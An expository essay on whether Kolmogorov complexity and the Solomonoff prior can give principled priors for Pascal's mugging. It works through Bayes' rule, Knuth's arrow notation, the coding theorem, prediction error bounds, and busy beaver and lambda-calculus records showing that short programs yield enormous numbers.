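# Can Kolmogorov complexity supply principled priors for very small probabilities?

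## The problem of the stranger's enormous promise

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory in which a stranger promises or threatens a finite but enormous outcome to obtain a small payment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, introduced it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows stand for operations that grow far faster than ordinary powers, and the universe does not contain enough atoms to write out the number's digits. Hardly anyone would pay, yet an agent that weighs each outcome by its probability seems bound to do so unless it gives the stranger's story a probability of roughly 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. It is hard to see where such a probability could come from.

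One proposed source of prior probabilities is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives hypotheses that need longer programs a lower starting probability. Yudkowsky had this proposal in mind when he devised the case. A person who meets the stranger calls the chance "small" and walks on. He asked what would happen to an artificial agent that calculated the chance and had no further step for rejecting a silly answer. If the calculation left even a minute probability that 3↑↑↑↑3 lives were at stake, that possibility would outweigh everything else the agent cared about, including the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he could not state the rule that justified refusing.

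### Priors, evidence and expected utility

An agent's prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. Bayes' rule then fixes how far the evidence should move that probability, and it is simplest when the probabilities are written as odds (a probability of 1/5 is odds of 1:4). In that form, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, also gives in logarithms, the rule is

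posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratios for separate pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Base-2 logarithms measure evidence in bits. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of about a million is twenty bits.

Yudkowsky's essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* illustrates the rule with a lottery in which a player must match six balls drawn from seventy. There are 131,115,985 combinations, so the prior odds on any one ticket are 1:131,115,984. The player has a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep provides two bits of evidence and shortens the odds to 1:32,778,996. If fourteen independent boxes of this kind all beep, the player has 28 bits, a likelihood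 ratio of 268,435,456 to 1, and the odds become about 2:1 in the ticket's favour.

Whether to buy the ticket is a separate question, and expected utility is the standard way to answer it. In the method Hájek and Jackson describe in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the ticket costs $1 and pays $100 million, and the agent values every dollar equally. Before any box has beeped, the ticket's expected return is 100,000,000 ÷ 131,115,985, or about 76 cents, so the agent should keep its dollar. After one beep, the expected return is about $3.05, so the agent should buy the ticket, even though it will almost certainly lose.

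Low priors are no great obstacle in everyday life, because strong evidence is easy to get. Before a man introduces himself, the odds that his name is Mark Xu are perhaps 1:1,000,000. Once he has said that it is, most people would bet on it at 20:1. Xu calculates in *Strong evidence is common* that the introduction gave them about 24 bits of evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the simpler example of flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the results. Anyone who does this ends up confident of a particular sequence that they would have put at a million to one beforehand.

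### How large the number is

The arrows come from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, built each operation by repeating the one before it. Multiplication is repeated addition, a single arrow is repeated multiplication (the ordinary power), a double arrow is the single arrow repeated, and so on. With threes:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
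- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high

That tower outgrows physical quantities within a few levels. Three levels give 7.6 trillion, and four give a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Knuth imagined filling a box big enough to hold the known universe with cubes smaller than protons, and the number of cubes had only 125 digits. The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has one more arrow than 3↑↑↑3 and equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

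This is why calling the stranger's story very improbable does so little good. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, then as many zeros as would fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still leaves, for any practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3. A short program can also compute 3↑↑↑↑3, which is why it causes trouble for a prior based on program length.

### Pascal's wager and ordinary long shots

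The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the usual modern reconstruction, in which wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists and every other outcome has finite utility. If p is the agent's probability that God exists, the expected utility of wagering is p × ∞ plus a finite term, which is infinite for any positive p, however small.

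Critics of the wager have mostly objected to its use of infinite utility. Hájek and Jackson point out that an agent who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager also has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is still infinity, so the argument doesn't single out wagering. They also note that the classical axioms of expected utility theory rule out infinite utilities. Neither objection works against the mugger, because half of 3↑↑↑↑3 is less than 3↑↑↑↑3 and the axioms allow large finite utilities.

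A third objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward exactly the conduct that others punish. Several readers of the 2007 post argued similarly that the stranger might, for all anyone knows, kill the people only if he gets the money. Yudkowsky answered that infinities are all the same size and so cancel easily, whereas two finite terms cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. An agent that calculates the two probabilities has no reason to expect them to be equal, and a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) would be enough for the stranger's threat to determine the decision. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a similar "many muggers" reply, in which each mugger has a possible counterpart who rewards the opposite choice. This may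 well describe how a sensible person should think about the offer. For an agent with a calculated prior, though, the balance would have to come out of the calculation, and the symmetry of the two stories in English does not show that it would.

Acting on a small chance can seem reasonable. Hájek and Jackson retell a case of Kaczmarek's in which a warlord offers, in return for a wallet, to release a medicine that could save millions of people if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying the warlord seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the stranger. One difference is that the agent can estimate the chance of snow from weather records, just as they can estimate the chance of winning a lottery by counting tickets, and neither estimate changes when the prize goes up. The stranger's story has no such records behind it, and the stranger is free to choose the prize. Yudkowsky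 came to regret coining the phrase "Pascal's mugging" because people had started to use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low.

### Bostrom's smaller offer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the case as a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in the journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet at about 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. Then the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.

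That answer costs him the wallet. He has now committed himself to one probability for promises of every size, and he values happy days in strict proportion to their number, with no upper limit. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10^16 days would be an even bargain, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18:

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

Pascal pays for an expected gain of 99 days. The mugger assures him that nothing in the deal is infinite.

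Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that 10^18 is much too small to raise the problem he had meant. Under a complexity penalty, the agent halves a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit of program length. Since 10^18 is about 2^60, a story that needs sixty more bits to specify loses enough probability to offset the value the promise adds. Yudkowsky was also quite willing to put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10^18. He argued that the promise has to involve at least two rounds of exponentiation, as a googolplex does, to grow faster than the exponential penalty.

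He is right about the number, but the reply does not help Bostrom's Pascal, who named 10^−16 without calculating it. Had he named 10^−30, the mugger could have promised 10^32 days and won by the same margin. An agent who makes up a probability loses to anyone who then makes a large enough promise. A rule for assigning priors gives the agent at least a chance of resisting, since a bigger promise might also get a smaller prior under the rule.

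### What would make a prior principled

The obvious defence is to assign a probability that shrinks as the promise grows. One reader of the 2007 post argued that anyone who can imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 victims can also imagine a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that "we can't just set the probability to anything we like." The reader then asked why the probability should have to come from a rigorous procedure when the utility comes from whatever a stranger happens to say. Yudkowsky denied that the utility comes from the stranger. A universe with 3↑↑↑↑3 victims would be just as bad if no one had mentioned it, and the open question is how probable such a universe was to begin with.

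"Principled" is a loose word, but this dispute suggests three requirements for a prior that is supposed to answer the stranger. The first is that it should follow from a general rule about hypotheses, not from the action the agent hopes to justify. Someone who puts the probability below 1/3↑↑↑↑3 because they would otherwise have to pay is reasoning backwards. A comment under the post recalls the physicists who had to work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd for them to skip the work on the ground that so many deaths must be improbable, since the number of deaths had no bearing on whether the air would burn. A general rule may still give the answer the agent wants, as long as someone could have stated it and applied it to lottery tickets and physical theories before the stranger turned up.

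The rule should also fix one number. If two agents follow it faithfully, and one refuses the stranger while the other pays, their decisions depend on something besides the rule. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the Solomonoff prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. Different choices give different priors, although advocates call the Solomonoff prior "objective" and "universal". The priors converge as data accumulate, but that is less help to someone who has almost no data when deciding whether to pay the stranger.

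Finally, an agent must be able to find the number, or at least approximate it. Yudkowsky insisted in the same discussion that priors have to come from "some computable procedure", and a definition can single out exactly one number without giving any way to calculate it. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so, as Neth observes, no scientist or AI system could use it to make predictions, although computable approximations exist. How accurate an approximation has to be depends on how large a value the agent will multiply it by. An error of one in ten billion in the chance of winning the lottery changes the value of the $100 million ticket by a cent. Even an error a googolplex times smaller in the probability of the stranger's story would be enough to decide whether the agent pays.

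## How program length becomes probability

The universal prior is based on the outputs of random programs. Anyone could begin to generate these outputs by flipping a coin to write a program and running it on a computer. Outputs that short programs can print turn up more often, because coin flips are more likely to produce a short program than a long one. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed using each output's chance of appearing as its prior probability.

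### Random bits on an input tape

The computer in the definition is a universal Turing machine, which has unlimited memory and can imitate every other computer. It reads its program bit by bit from an input tape. If a fair coin decides every bit on the tape, the tape starts with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n, because all n flips have to match. A ten-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves the chance, which is the only source of the complexity penalty.

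The machine must also detect where its program ends. The tape holds only zeros and ones, with no symbol to mark the end, so the program's own bits must indicate it. The usual solution is to allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free. If 11 were added, a machine that had just read 11 could not determine whether to run that program or read another bit.

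The chances of those four programs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Kraft's inequality covers every prefix-free set. Writing |p| for the length of program p,

Σ 2^−|p| ≤ 1

Of all the infinite sequences that the coin could produce, a fraction 2^−n start with a given n-bit program. Two programs can start the same sequence only if one is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free set. The fractions therefore don't overlap, and their sum is at most 1. Without the restriction, the two one-bit strings would contribute 1 to the sum, the four two-bit strings another 1, and so on without limit.

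### The shortest program and all the others

If U(p) is what the reference machine U prints when it runs program p and halts, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain its digits.

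Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a program that saves more than ten bits. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the general form of this counting argument.

A string may have many programs besides its shortest one, and the universal prior includes them all:

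m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over every program p with U(p) = x

*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) explains this as the probability that the machine prints x when coin flips supply the program. The formula does not contain K(x), and *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* develops the theory from sampling probabilities alone.

The connection with K(x) is a theorem, which Leonid Levin proved. In the form that appears in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every string x,

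c₁ × 2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ × 2^−K(x)

The left-hand side is easy, because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand side is more surprising. Suppose that x has about a million programs (2^20) of 120 bits each. Together they contribute 2^20 × 2^−120 = 2^−100 to the sum, a million times as much as any one of them. By the coding theorem, x must also have a program of roughly 100 bits, plus a constant, so its probability is still linked to the length of its shortest program.

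The proof constructs that program. A fixed decoder runs all programs in parallel and adds up the probability that has gone to each output. Whenever the total for x passes another power of two, say 2^−k, the decoder reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords reserved for x take up no more of the code space than the probability x has collected, so Kraft's inequality guarantees enough codewords for every string. The shortest codeword for x, with the decoder placed in front, is a program for x. The decoder is the same for every string, and its length accounts for the constant. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) calls it "miraculous" that a string with many programs also has a short one.

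Some texts do not distinguish m(x) from 2^−K(x). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, for example, defines the universal distribution as 2^−K(x). This is harmless for most theoretical purposes, but the theorem allows m(x) to be a thousand or a million times 2^−K(x), as long as a single constant bounds the ratio for every string.

### Why the total falls short of one

Some random programs run forever without finishing an output. Their share of the probability goes to no string, so the values of m(x) add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

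Prediction requires a slightly different sum, because an agent's observations so far are the beginning of an unfinished string. This sum, M(x), includes every minimal program whose output starts with x, whether or not the program ever halts. A program is minimal if it would fail to print x without its last bit. Otherwise, the sum would count the same program again with every possible string of extra bits appended. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

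Unlike ordinary probabilities, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. Suppose M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.02. The agent gives a 60% chance to a 0 and a 20% chance to a 1, and the remaining 20% belongs to programs that print nothing after x.

This matters to a Bayesian because an agent whose probabilities break the usual axioms can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes two remedies. Normalising shares out the missing probability in proportion at each step, which turns 60% and 20% into 75% and 25%. If Λ is the normalised prior, with Λ = 1 for the empty string, then

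Λ(x1) = Λ(x) × M(x1) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1))

and likewise for a 0. The other remedy is to leave the numbers alone and read the missing 20% as the probability that the string ends here. The odds on the next bit are 3:1 either way. Over many steps the corrections can build up more along some histories than others, so the two remedies may disagree about the distant future. There is also more than one way to normalise, which is a small embarrassment for a rule that is supposed to fix a single number.

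### Three strings in a toy language

A miniature programming language makes it possible to work out some of these probabilities exactly. It has three instructions:

- 0, followed by a bit, prints that bit for ever.
- 10, followed by a number n and a bit, prints the bit n times and then prints the opposite bit for ever.
- 11 copies the rest of the input tape to the output.

To show where a number ends, the language follows each binary digit with a 0 if more digits come after it and a 1 if it is the last. Ten is 1010 in binary, so it becomes 10001001. The table compares three outputs, each 1,000 bits long.

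| Output | Shortest program | Length | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | 0 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Ten zeros, then 990 ones | 10 10001001 0 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 |
| A random string | 11, then the string itself | 1,002 bits | 2^−1,002 |

The unbroken run of zeros is 512 times as probable as the string that changes after ten zeros, because its program is nine bits shorter. Eight of the eleven bits in the longer program encode the number ten. Other programs also print 1,000 zeros. One of them switches to ones after 5,000 zeros, and the copying instruction prints 1,000 zeros if the coin happens to produce that many in a row. Together, these alternatives raise the probability of 1/4 by less than a tenth of a percent.

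Suppose an agent has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the eleventh bit. The constant program contributes 1/4 to the probability of those ten zeros, the programs that switch after ten zeros or later contribute 14/2,048, and copying contributes 1/4,096, for a total of 1,053/4,096. Ten zeros followed by a 1 can come from a switch after exactly ten zeros, which has probability 1/2,048, or from copying, which contributes 1/8,192. These add up to 5/8,192, and dividing that by 1,053/4,096 gives a chance of about 1 in 421 that the run ends.

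The toy prior is also a semimeasure. One random tape in eight opens with 10 followed by a number whose first digit is 0. Such a number is not valid in the language, so the machine prints nothing. The first output bit is therefore 0 or 1 with probability 7/16 each, and normalising raises both probabilities to 1/2.

The toy language and a universal language differ in which strings count as random. In the toy language, the shortest program for the first thousand binary digits of π just copies them out, whereas a universal machine can run a program that calculates them. The order of the first two rows also depends on the language's instructions. A language whose shortest instruction printed ten zeros and then ones would reverse that order. A later section discusses this problem.

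### Dominance and the bound on errors

Each program so far describes one definite sequence, but many hypotheses are about chances, such as the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The computer scientist Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, includes these with a weighted average,

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

Here ν ranges over all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the data x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. The average agrees with M(x) up to a constant factor. Uncertainty about which definite world is real can therefore replace chance, just as someone who knows that a cat is behind one of two doors may be 60% confident that it is behind the first.

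Every term in the average is positive or zero, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x)

This property is called dominance. If a 100-bit program specifies a distribution that gives the data a probability of 1/1,000, the universal prior gives the same data a probability of at least 2^−100 × 1/1,000. No data can favour that distribution over the universal prior by more than 100 bits of evidence.

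Dominance leads to the main guarantee about predictions. For a sequence that some program generates, Rathmanner and Hutter give it as

Σ |1 − M(x_t | x_<t)| ≤ ln(1/w) = K(x) × ln 2

where the sum runs over every step t from 1 to infinity. M(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes at step t, after seeing all the earlier ones. The left-hand side is therefore the total probability that the predictor ever withholds from the truth. K(x) is the complexity of the whole infinite sequence, and w is its weight, 2^−K(x).

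The proof starts from the product of the predictor's probabilities for the first n bits. This product equals M of those n bits, which is at least w by dominance. The factor between M and ξ does not appear in this form of the bound. After taking logarithms, the values of −ln M(x_t | x_<t) add up to at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − a is at most −ln a for any probability a, the values of 1 − M(x_t | x_<t) also add up to at most ln(1/w).

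In the toy language the bound for the constant zeros is ln 4, or about 1.39, and for ten zeros followed by ones it is ln 2,048, or about 7.62. A sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^−1,000, yet the bound is only 693. The errors grow with the logarithm of 1/w, which is why a predictor can afford to start with tiny probabilities. Solomonoff's version covers sequences that come from any computable probability distribution μ:

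Σ_t Σ_x μ(x_<t) × (M(x_t | x_<t) − μ(x_t | x_<t))² < K(μ) × ln 2 + O(1)

The inner sum runs over all strings of length t, and O(1) stands for a constant. The total expected squared error is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

These results are impressive for a forecaster with a long run of data ahead, but less reassuring for someone who has just met the stranger, because a bound on the total error doesn't show when the errors occur. Hutter found essentially only one bound for single predictions. After n ones in a row, the predicted probability of a 0 is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it jumps up when n has a short description. After a sunrise every morning so far, a universal predictor would therefore assign a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 (day 1,048,576) than on an ordinary day near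 it.

The gap is bigger when the agent has to act. Hutter also proves that decisions based on the universal prior do almost as well in the long run as decisions based on the true distribution, but he assumes that the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1. One could rescale the stranger's threat to fit by counting the loss of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives as 1, but the shortfall his result permits would then be in the same units, and even one unit would be 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

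### The case for an objective prior

Philosophers call the question of where priors should come from the problem of the priors. The traditional answer is the principle of indifference, by which an agent with no reason to favour one hypothesis over another gives them equal probability. Rathmanner and Hutter show that this principle can give conflicting answers. Suppose someone draws a ball 1,000 times, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. An agent who is indifferent between the possible numbers of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, gives "all black" a probability of 1/1,001, while an agent who is indifferent between the possible sequences of colours gives it 2^−1,000. The principle cannot be applied to an infinite list of hypotheses at all, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity.

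Uniform priors also have trouble with general laws. Suppose there are a million ravens and the first thousand observed are all black. If every proportion of black ravens was equally likely at the start, the probability that all million are black is still only about 0.1%. The universal prior does better because it assigns substantial probability to a proportion of exactly 100%, which has a short description. That probability approaches 1 as more black ravens are observed.

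Rathmanner and Hutter see the universal prior as reconciling two old principles. The prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, which follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts. It also gives simpler hypotheses more probability, as Occam's preference for the simplest explanation requires. They derive this preference from indifference between long bit strings, giving every string of some great length l the same probability, 2^−l. A program of k bits can be padded to length l in 2^(l−k) ways, so its total probability is 2^(l−k) × 2^−l = 2^−k, which is higher for shorter programs.

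Hutter argues that any other prior that a short program can compute leads to error bounds that are about the same as the universal prior's or weaker. He also credits the universal prior with solving the problem of old evidence, which is how to assign a prior to a theory that someone thought of only after seeing the facts it explains. The prior of a theory H is 2^−K(H) no matter when someone thinks of it. If someone builds a complicated set of facts into H, H needs a longer program and so gets a lower prior.

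This last point partly meets the first requirement for a principled answer to the stranger. The rule existed before the stranger spoke, and it doesn't refer to what the agent would like to do. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and call the prior "completely objective", which is harder to accept. The urn example shows that indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and indifference between programs divides them up according to a programming language. Hutter's results showing that the prior doesn't depend on how one describes a problem likewise hold only up to a constant factor. A forecaster can ignore such a factor, since it adds only its logarithm to the error bound, but an agent who needs two opposite threats to cancel exactly can't ignore it.

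### Sentences, worlds and propositions

In the universal prior, a world is a complete output, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A proposition may be true in many worlds, and its probability is the total weight of all the programs that generate those worlds. "All ravens are black", for example, leaves nearly everything else about the world open, so Rathmanner and Hutter calculate its prior by adding up the weights of all the complete hypotheses that contain no non-black ravens. People often summarise the universal prior by saying that complicated claims are improbable, which confuses the length of a sentence, the complexity of a world, and the probability of a proposition.

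One could object that complexity then has no bearing on the prior of a hypothesis. "A and B and C and D" is about as long as "A or B or C or D", but the first can never be more probable than the second. In the toy language, after normalising, "the first ten bits are all zeros" has a probability of about 29%, and "the first ten bits include a zero" has a probability of about 71%. Long sentences can also be quite probable. Specifying the 874,212th bit takes a fairly long description, yet the probability that it is a 1 is exactly 1/2, because for every program that prints a 1 there, another of the same length prints a 0. Similarly, the denial of a very specific claim is about as long as the claim, but it is almost certainly true.

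The objection is correct about propositions, so a claim's probability can't be estimated by counting its words and halving for each one. It does not apply to worlds, because by the coding theorem the prior of a complete output x is 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, however many programs produce it. Long programs are so numerous that, by Kraft's inequality, most of them must have very low probabilities.

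A short sentence can even identify a world with a tiny prior. By definition, "the first string that no program shorter than 3↑↑↑↑3 bits can print" has no short program, so its prior is at most about 2 to the power of minus 3↑↑↑↑3. The sentence identifies the string without providing a way to compute it. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* poses a puzzle based on this gap between identifying and computing. For any probability distribution P, consider the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. Such a short description seems to justify giving the number a higher probability. If a short program can compute P, another short program can find the number by checking each one in turn, so the universal prior gives it far more probability than P does. If P is the universal prior itself, no program can carry out this search, and the number's probability stays tiny.

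The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, is different because a short program can compute it. But the agent needs the probability of a proposition, that this stranger will really kill that many people, and M(x) assigns probabilities only to what the agent observes. Two programs could print the same observations while only one of them also simulated the victims, whom the agent never sees. The agent would have to look inside the programs to decide in which of them the threat is genuine. The universal prior weights the programs but gives no rule for making that decision.

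Given such a rule, the agent could discard the programs that conflict with its past observations and compare the weights of the rest. It could know that the total weight of the programs in which the threat is genuine is not negligible, even without finding them all. If one such program is L bits long, the prior probability that the threat is genuine is at least 2^−L, and the observations that program predicts correctly can only raise that probability.

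## Why enormous outcomes need only short programs

If the shortest program in which the stranger's threat is genuine has L bits, refusing him carries an expected loss of at least N × 2^−L lives, where N is the number of victims. The complexity penalty protects the agent only if L grows by about one bit each time N doubles. L does increase with N, because the program has to generate all the victims, but it grows far more slowly than that when N follows a simple rule.

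### From a googol to a googolplex

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turns the threat into an offer to save lives, starting with a googol (10^100) of them. Since 10^100 is about 2^332, a hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a prior below about 10^−100, so the expected number of lives saved is less than about one. At 400 bits, the expected number is roughly 4 × 10^−21, so the agent can refuse to pay the five dollars.

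The stranger's story very probably takes more than 332 bits, enough for only about 42 characters of ordinary text. A program for it has to contain the laws of the outer universe and enough of the mind of the being who simulates our world to produce the offer. Yudkowsky compares Thor with Maxwell's equations as explanations of lightning. Thor sounds simpler in English, but a program that simulated his whole mind would be longer than one that simulated electromagnetism.

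Suppose the stranger now offers to save a googolplex of lives, 10 to the power of a googol. To offset that, the story would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, which is more than 10^20 bits for every atom in the observable universe. But changing a googol to a googolplex adds only four characters. In the programming language Python, where `**` means "to the power of", a googol is `10**100` and a googolplex is `10**10**100`. The extra characters add 32 bits, which divides the prior by about four billion, while the number of lives goes from a 1 with a hundred zeros to a 1 with a googol of zeros.

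The 332 bits describe the outer universe and the being's mind, and that description is the same length whether the stranger promises to save one life or a googol. The bits therefore lower the probability of everything he says by a fixed factor, which protects the agent only up to a fixed number of promised lives.

### How many bits a number needs

Any number N has a program that simply contains its binary digits, of which there are about log₂ N. The program must also show where the digits end. The toy language did this by adding a marker bit to every digit, but it is cheaper to state the number of digits first, with markers, and then give the digits plain. That leads to a ceiling for every N:

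K(N) ≤ log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂ N + c

where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. A googol has 333 binary digits, and the number 333 has nine, so this method takes 333 + 18 = 351 bits plus the constant.

Most numbers have no program much shorter than this ceiling, by the same counting argument that applies to strings. For these ordinary numbers the complexity penalty works as the agent would like. If the rest of the story takes S bits, the prior is about 2^−(S + K(N)), and with K(N) close to log₂ N the expected number of lives is

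N × 2^−(S + log₂ N) = 2^−S

which does not grow with N. An agent who met only ordinary numbers could ignore every stranger with a sufficiently complicated story.

But nobody can state an ordinary number the size of a googolplex, because reciting its digits at one per second would take about 10^100 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. If a stranger names a number that large in a sentence that amounts to instructions for calculating it, the number has a program about as long as the sentence plus an interpreter for the notation. The complexity penalty is therefore too small for exactly those enormous numbers that come up in conversation.

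### Record outputs from very short programs

Since 1962, when Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, computer scientists have studied how much a very small program can produce. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros and can write only zeros and ones. A state is an entry in the machine's rule table, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to go to next.

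BB(5) is 47,176,870. Nobody knows BB(6), but a contributor who uses the name mxdys broke the record for a lower bound twice in June 2025, nine days apart, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which volunteers in the search maintain, gives the resulting bound as roughly

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

and it was still the record in November 2026. Reading from the right, a tower of eight tens gives the height of a second tower of tens, which gives the height of a third. The bound is far larger than 3↑↑↑3, though far smaller than the stranger's 3↑↑↑↑3.

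Sixty bits are enough to specify the six-state machine. In *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, Tromp (2026) counts one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction and three for the next state, for each of the twelve combinations of a state and a symbol. This total assumes a reference machine that reads its input as the rule table of a six-state Turing machine. A general-purpose machine would need a fixed number of extra bits to interpret the table. BB counts steps rather than printed symbols, but Tromp finds no discernible difference in magnitude between the records for steps and symbols from six states upwards.

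In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson admitted that he did not yet understand how such a small machine could run for so long, and Shawn Ligocki, another record hunter, explained it in the comments. Each record machine runs a loop in which it applies a fast-growing function to a number, divides the result by a small number, halts if the remainder has one particular value, and otherwise repeats. The function is multiplication in the five-state champion, exponentiation in the 2022 six-state champion, and Knuth's double arrow in the current six-state champion. A machine can move up to the next operation in Knuth's arrow sequence by adding a loop around the previous one.

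Turing machines are awkward to program, and other languages do more with the same number of bits. Tromp uses the lambda calculus, in which programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. It has no built-in arithmetic, so the number 2 has to be defined as the function that applies another function twice. This takes 16 bits in Tromp's binary encoding, which is prefix-free. Applying one number to another raises the second to the power of the first, so a 34-bit program that strings together four 2s calculates 4, then 2^4 = 16, then 2^16 = 65,536. Each extra 2 adds four bits, which divides the prior by 16, and adds a level to the tower of exponents. A fifth 2 gives 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits, and a sixth gives a number larger than a googolplex.

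BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the largest known outputs for each program length. Some appear below, with the complexity penalty for that length.

| Program length | Size of the output | Complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 34 bits | 327,686 bits (the number 65,536) | 1 in 17 billion |
| 38 bits | More than 10^19,729, past a googol | 1 in 275 billion |
| 39 bits | About five times 3↑↑4, a number with 3.6 trillion digits | 1 in 550 billion |
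| 40 bits | About 10↑↑↑16, past a googolplex and 3↑↑↑3 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 44 bits | More than 10↑↑↑10↑↑↑16, past 3↑↑↑↑3 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| 49 bits | Past Graham's number | 1 in 563 trillion |

The 39-bit entry is exact. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026), researchers established on 10 June 2026 that no program of that length produces anything larger.

Graham's number, in the last row, is the 64th number in a sequence that starts with the stranger's 3↑↑↑↑3. Each later number is written as two threes with arrows between them, and the number of arrows is the previous number in the sequence. Tromp proves that a 49-bit program produces something bigger than Graham's number. As of March 2026, the smallest Turing machine known to exceed it had 14 states and took 168 bits in his encoding. The gap between 49 and 168 bits is large for a complexity penalty, but it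 makes no practical difference to the stranger's victim, because offsetting Graham's number would take about as many bits as its base-2 logarithm, more than any physical process could write down.

Tromp describes busy beaver functions as something like the inverse of Kolmogorov complexity, since they give the largest object that a program of a given length can produce. They grow faster than any computable function. To see why in the lambda calculus, suppose a k-bit program could compute the maximum output size for every program length. Writing down a number n takes 5n + 6 bits, and squaring it takes a fixed number more, so a program of about 5n + k + 26 bits could compute the maximum for length n² and print a number of that size. The printed number would take up more bits than that maximum. Once n² is greater than 5n + k + 26, a program shorter than n² bits would therefore exceed the maximum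 for length n², which is impossible. A steeper penalty doesn't help if it is still a computable function of program length. An agent that squared the usual penalty, or gave an L-bit program a weight of one over a googol to the power of L, would still find programs whose outputs outgrew the penalty.

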